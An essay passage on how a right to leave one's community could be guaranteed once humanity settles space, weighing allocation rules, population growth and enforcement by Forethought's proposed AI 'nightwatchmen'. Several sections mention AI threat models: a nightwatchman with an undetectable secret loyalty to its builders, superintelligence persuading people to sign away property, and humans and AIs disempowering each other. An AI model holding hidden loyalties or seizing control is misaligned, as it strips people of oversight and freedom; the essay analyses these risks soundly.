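Resources may still need to be reserved for people who want to leave, even once humanity can reach other stars. Toby Ord counts two or three reachable galaxies for every living person, but nearly all of that is too far away to help someone trying to leave a space habitat, and the nearby resources that could help her are a tiny part of the total. There is also no obvious limit to how much people would claim. They don't need a thousand mansions, but *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* points out that the number of years a person could live, perhaps as a mind running on computers, grows almost in proportion to the energy she controls, so the owner of a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

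Population growth could use up the surplus too. If each reachable galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and the population grew by 1% a year, there would be only one star per person after about 2,600 years. Ships would have reached only a tiny fraction of those stars by then. Still, while resources are plentiful, setting some aside for leavers takes very little from anyone else, which is a good reason to do it early.

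A more modest scheme would promise each leaver enough to live on and say nothing about the rest. This is a much better objection, because it shows how little a guarantee might fix. Let R be the total of usable resources, N the number of people who could call on the guarantee at the same time, and m the minimum share. The guarantor can keep its promise as long as

N × m ≤ R

If there are a million units of resources and a thousand people are each guaranteed at least one, the guarantee covers 0.1% of the total. It allows countless distributions of the rest, from perfect equality to one person owning all of it. The reserved part doesn't have to lie idle either, since a person's share can support her at home until she leaves and takes it with her.

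The designers still have to decide what happens as the population grows. If m is a fixed amount, the guarantee covers more and more of the total, and when N reaches a million it becomes an equal division of everything. After that, somebody has to limit births or break the promise. If m is a fixed fraction of an equal share, such as the thousandth suggested in the plan for AI-free galaxies, the guarantee never covers more than that fraction of the total. But each person's minimum shrinks as the population grows and could fall below what she needs to survive. Guaranteeing "enough" therefore leaves most of the distribution open, but the designers must decide who will have less as the population grows.

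Economists might expect markets to provide the destinations. Plenty of cities want residents, and Nozick argues that buying up all of a scarce resource gets harder as the price of what remains rises. But Widerquist's swimmer could choose among the island's ten owners and still had to work for one of them. Widerquist cites the legal scholar Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that if the law gives other people ownership of everything a person could feed herself with, it coerces her into offering her services to one of them. Widerquist compares choosing among such owners to letting a prisoner choose his concentration camp, which would not mean he had consented to being in one.

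After transformative AI, the owners of possible destinations might not want the services of a person who leaves. A few communities would probably admit her anyway, out of kindness or in the hope of a convert, but nobody can promise that such communities will always exist. Markets would help her far more if she arrived with a share of resources, because many owners would then compete to have her as a tenant or customer. The guarantor might have to provide only one open city, for people whom every owner refused, and let the market supply the other destinations.

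People could put off the decision until they, or their AI systems, understand it better. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers says that AI systems might be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all these problems, and that people should mostly be handing such questions over to them by the stage the epilogue describes. The writer also admits that making AI systems this competent may be very hard. Waiting would lose little territory, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly.

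But if people may take whatever they can reach during that century, the resources will go to whoever is fastest. Forethought warns about this grab for space resources. In its essay on space expansion, it adds that a free-for-all could lead people to waste much of what they were racing for, by burning resources to push their probes closer to the speed of light. It suggests delaying expansion until people have settled the rules. So postponement works only if somebody stops the race, and a ban on new claims is itself a temporary allocation rule. People who want to leave in the meantime will also need something to live on. With those two provisions, the objection does weaken step 5, because the designers could fix a minimum at the start and decide nearly everything else later.

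The last objection is that every scheme with property rights distributes resources somehow, so the distribution can't be blamed on the right of exit. Forethought's own proposal, for example, would put an AI "nightwatchman" on every probe to enforce a very short universal code. The essay calls this a lock-in event but suggests that it may be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe. Yet the code requires everyone to respect property rights, which nobody can enforce without knowing who owns what.

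A scheme without property would have the same problem. *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements* considers whether nearly every attempt to acquire natural resources has failed to meet the proviso. One conclusion would be that everyone may use anything and nobody may exclude anyone else. In practice, the strong would then get most of the resources. Present owners may lose out in any case. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the assumption that shares in an AI company will one day be tradable for galaxies. If existing property rights don't survive, a guarantor will have to enforce a leaver's share directly instead of relying on those rights to protect it.

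Designers had to fix some allocation rule. This counts against calling the scheme minimal, because the scheme would distribute resources even without a right of exit. Guaranteeing an effective right of exit also requires designers to permanently rule out the many systems of property that would let owners claim everything and turn newcomers away.

### A minimum or a full distribution?

The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that somebody must guarantee leavers a minimum of resources, and a much stronger one, that somebody must fix a full distribution of resources, which settles who gets what. The table lists what a person has to accept to get from a right of exit to each conclusion.

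| Premise | Needed for a guaranteed minimum? | Needed for a full distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must be able to use the right, at all later times | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomers can't count on earning a living | Yes | Yes |
| Owners could claim everything and refuse newcomers | Yes | Yes |
| Leavers must have a particular share relative to other people | No | Yes |
| Later generations can't safely decide about the rest | No | Yes |

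The case for a minimum is strong. Its most doubtful premise is the one about earning a living, and even if wages hold up, they may buy a newcomer less and less land. The case doesn't require equality, because a woman with a secure home, a decent income and neighbours who can't threaten her has an effective right to leave even if other people own whole galaxies.

To argue that guaranteeing exit requires fixing a full distribution of resources, a critic needs a reason to care about relative shares. Otsuka has one, since he thinks that people have equal claims to the natural world, but that is a separate theory of justice and doesn't follow from the value of being able to leave. A critic could argue instead that very rich neighbours will eventually dominate the leaver or outbid her for everything she needs. This worry is serious, but its force depends on how well the guarantor protects her,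 and limits on what the rich may do with their wealth might address it. The critic must also show that the rest of the distribution has to be settled now. That could be true of some decisions, such as whether to launch probes that nobody can recall, but not of all.

Guaranteeing a minimum still commits designers to a substantive view about distributive justice. Nozick would reject the minimum if it took wealth from one community to support another's dissenters, and Kukathas would say that it goes beyond what freedom requires. Designers can claim that the minimum is roughly neutral between the farmer, the monk and the programmer, since its purpose is to let any of them leave, but not that it is neutral between theories of justice such as Nozick's and Otsuka's.

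They could, however, give it a form Nozick invented. Nozick wrote that every owner's title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso, which limits what later owners may do with the property. Designers could keep this limit but set a higher standard than his. Every claim to an asteroid or a star would then carry a permanent duty to give up part of it whenever leavers would otherwise fall below the minimum. Someone who bought the star a thousand years later would have no grounds to call this theft, because she would have bought it on those terms.

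## Which allocation rules would keep exit open for later generations?

People could divide the resources of space fairly among everyone alive and still leave nothing for anyone born afterwards. Every rule therefore has to work for the latecomer, a girl born in a closed settlement 500 years after the division to parents who have sold or spent everything they had. She has to be able to leave when she grows up. Most children would be better placed, but a right that belongs to everybody has to work for people whose parents were careless or unlucky, or gave everything to the elders.

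### Claims that people can sell

The AI 2040 scenario deals with space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team kept this material out of the main story because they worried that details such as how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The epilogue reportedly distributes tradable claims on space resources widely. According to a critique published in July 2026, allowing these trades lets the rich buy up other people's galaxies.

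This rule fails the latecomer. According to a rough estimate from an online discussion, if all the galaxies people can reach were together worth as much as all the assets on Earth, each galaxy would cost about $25,000 and an equal share would sell for about $60,000, roughly the average person's wealth. A couple might reasonably prefer $120,000 now to several galaxies they will never see. If the latecomer's parents made that choice and spent the money, she would have nothing, while the buyer's heirs would still own the galaxies.

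There is still a good case for letting people sell. Someone who wants a flat in an open city has little use for a galaxy millions of light years away, and if she can't sell it, she may be unable to pay the rent. A buyer who wants the galaxy will probably do more with it. *Liberalism Forever* argues that in the far future markets would still aggregate information, allocate goods efficiently and encourage innovation, and that democracies could still redistribute wealth peacefully. If so, people could trade freely now and leave future voters to provide for latecomers.

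That would leave a lot to later voters. A sale can benefit the buyer and the seller without benefiting the seller's descendants, who had no say in it. Voters can also tax only the owners they have authority over, and the owner of a distant galaxy may not be one of them. (All of this assumes that powerful people would honour old claims in the first place, which *On Owning Galaxies* doubts.)

### What happened to Russia's vouchers?

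The July critic compares the epilogue's design to Russia's voucher privatisation, in which ordinary Russians received a stake in state companies, mostly sold it cheaply, and saw a few people take control within a decade. The first part is about right. From October 1992, the government gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares, put into an investment fund or sell. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, and many people needed cash. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny calculated that, at voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion.

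Russia's voucher privatization suggests that when everyone receives a claim at once and few people have cash, the price can fall until those few can buy a great deal. Most people might therefore sell their galaxies in the AI 2040 scenario, although one reader doubts it because there isn't enough money on Earth to buy them all. But Russians were selling during an economic collapse, and people with a large citizen's dividend would be under less pressure to sell.

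The vouchers explain only part of what followed. In most companies, managers and workers used a rule that let them buy 51% of the shares, and managers often then took control. Some of the most famous fortunes came from a separate 1995 scheme called loans for shares, in which the government pledged its stakes in oil and metal companies to banks. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, ran the auction for 45% of the oil company Yukos, and a company linked to the bank won it for $159 million, $9 million above the minimum. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that sale.

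Czechoslovakia forbade people to sell their vouchers, but control became concentrated there too. Investment funds promised large payouts to people who entrusted their voucher points to them, and the funds collected around 70% of all points in the first round, in 1992. A rule against selling therefore also has to cover arrangements that work like a sale.

### Claims that nobody can sell

The July critic would ban people from selling a claim on space, using it as security for a loan or leasing it out for a thousand years. The critic notes that people already accept similar bans. Americans can't sign over their future Social Security benefits, for example, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. The supplement reportedly suggests only a waiting period before people can sell. That might stop someone from selling on impulse, but it wouldn't help a child born centuries after the period ended.

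A complete ban on selling claims would not stop the latecomer's parents from using theirs up, for instance by mining their asteroid until nothing useful was left. She would have a claim of her own only if the rule created one when she was born.

In 1971, the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars to new corporations owned by Native people. Alaska Natives alive on 18 December of that year generally received 100 shares, which they could not sell for 20 years. Those born later received none unless a relative gave or left them some. Congress later extended the ban on sales until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and allowed corporations to issue new shares to people born after the deadline. Several have done so, which reduced the portion of the company that each existing shareholder owns.

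A claim that nobody can sell is also less useful to someone who wants to leave. The critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output to Earth. That could work for an asteroid, but a shipment from Andromeda would take at least two and a half million years. The guarantor could let people swap distant claims for nearby ones, at whatever rate it thought fair.

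An allocation rule could also let people sell a claim for a limited time. Under a rule in the Book of Leviticus, farmland returned to the seller's family every fiftieth year, the jubilee. The price of a field depended on how many harvests remained until then, so the buyer was in effect renting it. Scholars doubt that the Israelites ever fully practised this, but a similar rule would let parents raise money without selling their grandchildren's land. Someone born later would find the claim back in her family, though she might have to share it with many cousins.

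### Releasing resources in stages

People could instead leave most resources unallocated for now. According to the July critic, the supplement suggests distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The critic prefers to allocate by distance, dividing everything within 1,000 light years now and letting some later competition or civic process assign each further 1,000-light-year shell.

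Under either plan, people could correct mistakes between rounds. Forethought recommends a similar approach for major new institutions, whose rules would lapse unless their members renewed them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

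Reserving resources by distance would do little for the latecomer. Everything within 1,000 light years would already have an owner, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 10,000 years to reach anything unowned. Releasing resources over time is better, because people could hold back some of those nearby. But on the schedule above, she would be born 400 years after the second release and 500 years before the third. To avoid such gaps, the guarantor could release a little every year and include in each release places where a person could arrive alive and make a living.

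A competition might shut her out as well. Someone who already owns a star can use its energy to become far more capable than someone who owns nothing, and could then win every later round. The critic accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for this advantage.

Someone would also have to keep early settlers away from resources not yet released. Forethought proposes AI nightwatchmen, an idea it takes from the supplement. They could do this, but only if their code protected resources nobody owns yet as well as private property.

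### Blocks of space for governments

The United States and China might find it easier to agree if each government received a block of space to run as it liked. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* considers it entirely acceptable to trade away half of everything humanity could ever reach, while acknowledging that other people may disagree. It also predicts that everyone will probably die by default. If so, a deal that prevents this is well worth giving up half the universe.

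Another reader of the plan worries about who would live in the other half, because a dictator who received such a block could have arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people. That figure matches the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if people lived as simulations on computers. One country would get only a fraction of the universe, but even a tenth could support 10⁵¹ lives. The reader thinks it would be wrong to promise a dictator that he can do whatever he wants with so many people, even if their lives were worth living.

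If the latecomer were born in such a block, her parents' spending would hardly matter, because the government might own everything anyway. She could leave only if the government let her. Readers discussing the scenario mention that it bans slavery and torture everywhere, and one suggests adding a right of exit, which the scenario doesn't specify.

Even that would do little for someone a billion light years from the border. Negotiators could make each grant conditional on open cities inside the block, close enough for any resident to reach and run by someone other than the recipient. A dictator would be less likely to sign a deal with that condition, so the negotiators would have to decide how much risk of losing the deal to accept for it.

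### A separate world for each person

At the opposite extreme, *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give every person a separate utopia. An AI advocate would build it according to what that person would want on reflection. Common rules would forbid unwanted torture and stop anyone from using their utopia as a weapon.

People alive at the start could easily get away from each other, but anyone born later would live in a world that somebody else owned. In the discussion that followed, Roko predicted that most people, given the resources, would want a utopia full of other humans with themselves at the top. The proposal requires any newly created mind to consent enthusiastically to being created. An owner's AI could meet that requirement by designing minds that were sure to agree. Even without such design, a person who was glad to exist at first may want to leave at thirty. She would then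 need her own territory, which would have to come from somebody who already had one.

Some people would also care deeply about what happened in other people's utopias. Roko suggested that anyone could block another person's project by giving up as many resources as that person had put into it. Both sets of resources would then be destroyed. Since both sides would lose, Roko expected them to negotiate, and thought nobody would need to attack the whole system to stop one thing inside it.

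Thomas Cederborg replied that people with few needs could use this rule to ruin everybody else. Suppose ten people who only want a long, simple life each hold one unit of resources. They could give up nine units to destroy the holdings of nine people they dislike, and still have a tenth of a unit each, which might be enough for them. They could also threaten people one at a time to make them change how they live, and would lose nothing until somebody refused. In another of Cederborg's examples, a majority of 55% destroys everything the other 45% own, which uses up 90% of all resources and leaves the majority with the remaining 10%.

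Many people in strict religious communities have few needs. If the 4,000 members of a settlement had equal shares and could spend them to block a leaver's plans, they could destroy everything she owned by each giving up about 0.025% of their share. The elders would hardly notice the loss, and nobody else would dare to leave.

Cederborg also doubts that rules written by humans could anticipate every loophole. Suppose Bob believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate is forbidden to torture anybody, but it could create a mind very like Steve's that would welcome being created and would then suffer horribly because of its own nature. Cederborg would rather give people a say in the goals AIs have for them.

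Roko's answer was a "cosmic block", which would hide each utopia's existence from the others, apart from a few fixed tests such as whether torture is happening there. This might protect Steve. But if the block also kept people inside a utopia from learning about the others, the latecomer wouldn't know she could live anywhere else. The fixed tests would have to include whether anyone inside wanted to leave.

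### More people, the same resources

Population growth makes all these rules harder to sustain. If N people share a fixed pool of resources R equally, each of them gets

R / N

With growth of 1% a year, N is about 145 times as large when the latecomer is born (1.01⁵⁰⁰) and about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). An equal share of the Earth's land would fall from 1.8 hectares now to about 125 square metres at her birth and less than one square metre after a thousand years. An equal share of the Sun's output would remain useful for longer. It would still be about 5 kilowatts after 3,000 years, roughly twice what the average person uses now, but a quarter of a watt after another thousand.

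New territory can't keep up with a population that grows at a constant percentage rate. If settlers spread out at a constant speed, the volume of space they have reached after t years is proportional to t³, so it grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year. After 300 years, that growth rate is down to 1%, and it keeps falling. From then on, a population that grows at 1% a year will have less and less space per person, even if its ships travel at almost the speed of light.

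Population growth may not continue at this rate. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. But groups that have many children become a larger share of the population over time. The number of Amish, for example, doubles about every 20 years.

Copying could be far faster. If people can live as software, one person could copy herself, and each copy could do the same. If their number doubled every year, there would be 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, of them after 33 years, slightly more than everyone alive in 2026. If it doubled every day, this would take 33 days. A guarantor that counted every mind equally would then owe her and her copies about half of everything. One reader raised this problem against the July critic's plan for later rounds, and added that people could also have huge numbers of children and secretly train them to be loyal.

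### Whose freedom should give way?

One remedy is to let people inherit only from their parents, and to make copies split the share of the person they came from. Nobody's share then shrinks because other people have children or make copies. But the rule limits what children receive because of choices they didn't make, and a child whose parents spent everything receives nothing. Even if nobody spends their share, it shrinks when families are large. If every couple in a community has four children, and those children marry within the community, each generation inherits half as much per person as the one before. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, a child receives about a millionth of the original share.

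Shares can also become too small to be useful as they are divided among heirs. In the late nineteenth century, the American government divided much tribal land into plots for individual Native Americans, and held many of them in trust so that the owners could not freely sell them. Their heirs inherited fractions of the plots, which were then divided again among later heirs. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot with 439 owners, where the owner with the smallest share was entitled to one cent every 177 years.

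A reserve for newcomers restricts the people already here, who have to leave part of the pool alone. If the population grows by 1% a year and each newcomer gets as much as each founder, a reserve of half of everything lasts only 70 years. A reserve of 99% lasts about 460 years and runs out a few decades before the latecomer is born. Promising only a minimum makes a reserve last much longer. If the minimum is a thousandth of what an equal share was worth at the start, a reserve of half of everything would support 500 newcomers for every founder, enough for about 625 years.

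Shares could also return to the reserve when their owners die. With a stable population, the reserve might then never run out. But according to Astral Codex Ten, people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100. If owners don't die, the guarantor would have to collect from them some other way, perhaps through a yearly charge on what they own.

Limits on reproduction restrict would-be parents, sometimes brutally. China held most urban couples to one child from around 1980 until 2015, and officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. A scheme meant to let people live as they choose could hardly do the same. A milder rule would let anyone have a child if they first set aside a minimum share of resources for it, but rich people could then have as many children as they liked, while poor people might be unable to have any.

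The July critic suggests counting a person and all her clones as one person. This protects everyone who doesn't copy themselves but disadvantages the copies. A copy who has lived apart for fifty years has her own friends and opinions, and may want to get away from the others as badly as anyone in the settlement wants to leave the elders, but if there were a thousand copies, she would have only a thousandth of a share. People could also evade the rule by changing each copy slightly, so an official would have to decide how different two minds must be before they count as two people.

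Births and copying probably need different rules. Births are slow enough for a reserve to cover them for centuries, and the burden falls on owners, who can bear it most easily. For copying, the milder rule about children seems right. Anyone who wants to make a copy would first have to give it at least the minimum share, in its own name. This favours the rich, but it doesn't require officials to control anyone's body, and it stops people from multiplying at everyone else's expense. The guarantor would also need to apply the rule to other people who can be made as quickly as copies, or the owners would make those instead.

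The table applies the test to each rule, assuming that the latecomer's parents have left her nothing.

| Rule | Could the latecomer leave? | What would improve her chances |
|---|---|---|
| Equal claims that people can sell | No, unless somebody chooses to help her | A minimum share that later owners must fund |
| Equal claims that nobody can sell | Only if she receives one at birth | New claims for newcomers, and a right to swap distant claims for nearby ones |
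| Claims that people can sell for a limited time | Perhaps, once the claim returns to her family | A claim in her own name |
| Release by distance | Not within an ordinary lifetime | Holding back some places nearby |
| Release over time | Only if a release comes while she is alive | Small releases every year |
| Blocks for governments | Only if her government lets her | Open cities inside every block |
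| A separate territory for each person | Only if newcomers receive territory too | A ban on paying to block other people's plans |
| A reserve that guarantees a minimum | Yes, for as long as the reserve lasts | A yearly charge on owners, and a duty to provide for any copy |

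## Who would enforce the guarantee, and could it be corrected?

A reserve of land and energy would not help the latecomer if the elders kept the airlock shut and nobody could make them open it. The guarantor has to be nearby and stronger than any community it might need to overrule. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used state troops to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. They could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers, who arrived from Kentucky within a day.

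Space makes that kind of rescue much harder. Forethought imagines an aggressor who conquers an inhabited galaxy. The neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than send an expedition to punish the aggressor. For a person who wants to leave, delay becomes a problem at much shorter distances, because she has only one lifetime. If help had to come from Proxima Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light, a thirty-year-old who complained would be 76 when it arrived, and the elders who had locked her in would probably have died without fearing punishment.

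In a note to the essay, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler, who observes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once took from England to Australia. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, about 17 times as long.

### An AI on every probe

Forethought proposes putting a superintelligent nightwatchman on every probe that leaves the solar system, to police the settlers. Under its code, people would have to respect property rights, and they could not destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Some physicists think destroying the universe is possible, because space itself could collapse into a different state, in a bubble that grows at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation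 could trigger this deliberately.

To enforce the code, the nightwatchman would always have to be able to defeat everyone else in the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and audit how people used computing power. It would also check that every new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and follow rules against wasteful racing. People could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with other star systems, and it might collect taxes for public goods. Slow probes, and those that can't build copies of themselves, would not need a nightwatchman. But the first nightwatchmen would have to be ready before anyone launched a dangerous probe, because one sent later might never catch up.

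Legitimate authorities could update the code by radio, for example if everyone voted to ban something new or scientists discovered another way to destroy the universe. Forethought leaves open who would vote. Counting the votes would be slow, since a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. The expansion of the universe would also eventually cut distant settlements off from all messages.

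The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every star system they could reach and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. It would then be reasonable to stop guarding against disasters that spread, because they could no longer spread between galaxies, but people would still need a guarantee of exit. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, and some of those people would live in closed settlements. The essay concedes that the nightwatchmen could no longer prevent suffering after switching off, and they could no longer guarantee exit either.

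### What would it take to add exit?

Nothing in the sketched code would get the woman out of her settlement. The property rule might even help the elders keep her there, because they own the airlock. The ban on suffering does apply inside communities, but it covers only astronomical suffering, and a few thousand unhappy people fall far short of that. Otherwise, Forethought wants the nightwatchman to let people govern themselves "in whatever way they wish", which could include stopping members from leaving.

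A nightwatchman that enforced exit would need much more contact with ordinary people. Forethought expects that a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility, but a religious settlement may have no such facility. To help the woman, the nightwatchman would have to know that she existed, so the elders could not be allowed to hide children from it. She would need a private way to ask to leave, and a way to check that she was talking to the real nightwatchman, because the elders could build a fake one to find out who had doubts.

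After she asked to leave, she would need somewhere safe to wait and a ship that the settlement had to let dock. Her parents might need protection too. The nightwatchman would have to hold her share of resources where the elders couldn't touch it. It would also have to keep an open city in her own star system, even if a single church owned everything else there, because the next star could be decades away.

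The nightwatchman would sometimes have to decide whether a request to leave was genuine. The person asking might be a twelve-year-old girl, or a man whose brothers want his house and have told him to go. To find out, the nightwatchman would have to question people alone and perhaps examine what their tutors had taught them, which would give it a great deal of power over private life.

Exit is less demanding in one respect, because a guarantee of it can tolerate some failures. Forethought wants the expected number of failures to be far below one across all civilisations, roughly 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars and the whole future, because a single failure could be fatal to everyone. A guarantor of exit that missed one in a thousand people who wanted to leave would fail that person badly but still be worth having. People could therefore start guaranteeing exit long before anyone had built a nearly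 perfect machine.

### A guarantor that nobody can leave

Forethought acknowledges that its proposal has drawbacks. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress. If it were too narrow or too easy to change, dangerous people could evade or rewrite it. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could endanger every colony at once. Using many designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one of them was flawed.

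The best number of designs depends on what the flaw would do. Suppose that each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman has it. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If one flawed nightwatchman could let somebody destroy everything, a single design is much safer than 100 different ones. But if the flaw only stops people from leaving, the expected number of people trapped is the same with one design or 100, and with 100 most colonies would still have a working guarantor that might notice the problem and help. This is a reason to have a separate set of AI systems guarantee exit. They would need to be stronger than any settlement, but not as strong as the nightwatchmen.

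Forethought's essay accepts that so much surveillance may be incompatible with some ideas of freedom and privacy. It says that we shouldn't trust any government with it today, because tools for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought hopes that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce the narrow code and do nothing else, and it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees of this. Forethought's survey of ways to improve the long-run future describes research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help someone seize power. One danger they identify is an AI with a secret loyalty that nobody can detect. If the nightwatchman were secretly loyal to its builders, they would rule every colony.

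Adding a right to leave makes Forethought's condition harder to meet. Engineers could probably define "no probe leaves without a nightwatchman" precisely enough to prove that a system obeys it, but "anyone who truly wants to leave may do so" is much harder to define. They might be able to prove that a system obeys a narrower rule, such as one that gives any adult who asks in a private room a seat on the next ship and control of her share of resources. But this rule would not help children, or adults who didn't know about the room.

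Even a guarantor that worked perfectly would be an authority nobody could escape. A nightwatchman on every probe would take away the "limitless possibility for escape from world politics" that Peter Thiel, quoted by Forethought, hopes space offers. Nozick and Scott Alexander can defend a harsh community by saying that its members may leave, but that argument wouldn't justify the guarantor, because people would live under it wherever they went. They could only try to change it by objecting, which Hirschman calls voice.

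Being unable to escape the guarantor seems to matter little if it only helps people leave their communities. It seems to matter much more if the guarantor also collects taxes, audits every computer and interviews every child. People could set up several guarantors, so that someone mistreated by one could appeal to another. But if the guarantors disagreed and fought, everyone would end up under whichever one won.

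### Should a ban on slavery come with a right to leave?

In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter called UmamiCuboid doubted that it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The reader who suggested adding exit rights to the scenario's bans on slavery and torture was replying to this comment, and thought a ban on brainwashing would be harder to write. But the reader argued that the likely alternative to tolerance was an all-out war over whose values would rule the future, and that after centuries of religious wars, "live and let live" had worked better than most other deals.

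UmamiCuboid replied that laws against slavery and torture are "nowhere near sufficient" and not well defined. (The scenario's supplement on space governance itself says that a superintelligence might have to work out exactly what these laws cover.) UmamiCuboid also questioned how well live and let live works, arguing that the American troop withdrawal from Afghanistan was obviously terrible for the country's women. UmamiCuboid thinks it would be best to hand such decisions to a well-aligned superintelligence, though this may be politically harder.

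Exit rights would not be an easy way to make intolerant governments acceptable. In December 2021, the Taliban told drivers in Afghanistan not to take women on journeys of more than about 72 kilometres without a close male relative. A right of exit would forbid this rule, but somebody would have to enforce that right inside the country, and the United States had just given up trying to control Afghanistan after twenty years.

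However, a ban on slavery also has to be enforced inside each territory. Inspectors already visiting every settlement to look for slaves could privately ask each person they met whether she wanted to leave. Guaranteeing exit would therefore add less work for the scenario's guarantor than for Forethought's nightwatchman, which might never speak to most residents. A right to leave would also make the ban easier to apply, because a person who must work for the elders and may not leave is close to being their slave.

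### Would anyone honour her claim?

Forethought's code tells the nightwatchman to respect property, but today's property claims might not survive until the nightwatchman is in place. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that these claims are entries in government databases and matter only while somebody powerful backs them. The Aztecs were rich, but the better-armed Spanish took their gold. A superintelligence that nominally respected property could persuade people to sign everything away, and a group of AIs might respect one another's property but not ours. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth.

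*Dos Capital* is just as doubtful, and finds it odd that an essay assuming people will own galaxies also calls for heavy wealth taxes. It points out that such taxes are the "nice" way of not respecting private property.

Scott Alexander replied to *On Owning Galaxies* that the survival of property is one of many possibilities worth considering. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. But companies might succeed in building superintelligence that follows published rules, as they are trying to do with today's systems. Those rules would probably require it to obey the law. Money could then keep its value, partly because rich people would want it to and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Critics answered that new elites often displace old ones when technology changes quickly, and that a company might align its AI to its own interests.

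Another reader put the chance that a superintelligence would ignore property at over 90%, but described how something like property could survive. The few people in control of the AI might divide the universe into slices. In each slice, an AI would obey the owner, except that it would not allow torture and would not interfere with other slices. People born in a slice would have a right to leave only if those few people had thought to add one.

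Some writers think that property would be safer if AIs owned some too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs may otherwise each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even with heavy losses. They propose giving AIs the basic legal rights that companies have, such as making contracts and holding property. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that owners have reason to fear a general habit of expropriation, because they may be next. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs that had come to rely on the property system would not rob or kill humans, because this would undermine it.

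History also gives some reason to expect institutions to last. *Liberalism Forever* says that Marx saw real problems in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages, but wrongly predicted that they would end in crisis. It credits the institutions of liberal countries with steering those countries away from the worst outcomes. But workers there had power because their employers needed them and they could strike, and people who live on a dividend would not have that power.

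These arguments offer little protection to the latecomer. Assadi's argument gives owners a reason to protect one another, but the latecomer's minimum share comes out of what they own, and they might feel more secure without it. She would be safer if her claim were a direct instruction to the guarantor, such as to supply anyone who leaves with a certain amount of living space and energy. That instruction could still hold if every land registry and stock exchange collapsed, but not if humans lost control of the guarantor.

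### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Waiting would let people learn more before they bound themselves to anything. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good bargains are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. In its main example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they have, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed

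√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both should prefer it. But a government that thought it had more than about a 92% chance of winning would refuse an even split, and one that had already won would have no selfish reason to offer anything.

The same reasoning applies to exit. As long as no church or government knows whose territory its members' descendants will live in, each has a reason to want a way out for them. A church that already owns a whole star system has much less reason to want one. This favours agreeing on the basic promise early, even if most of the details come later.

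But early bargains can be very bad for people who have no part in making them. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, with no maps and only the accounts of one voyage. The people already living there had no say, and Brazilians still speak Portuguese as a result of the agreement. An early bargain can also stop people from leaving. In 1787, the American states agreed on a constitution that required them to return people who escaped from slavery in other states. This requirement lasted until slavery was abolished in 1865, after a civil war. Two great powers dividing up space might likewise agree to send back each other's runaways.

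They would also need a way to hold each other to the agreement, and Forethought considers several. The two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single act of cheating. Each could install AI systems that would punish it for breaking the agreement. Or they could build an impartial military together, run by AI systems whose only purpose was to enforce the treaty and keep order. In the past, anyone who captured such a force would have ruled the world, but AI systems that both sides had designed and could inspect might be much harder to capture. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but worries that political leaders may find the methods too strange and untested to trust.

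### Expiry dates and renewals

In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The renewal clauses that Forethought recommends might similarly run for 20 years. If AI made history move much faster, they could run for a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

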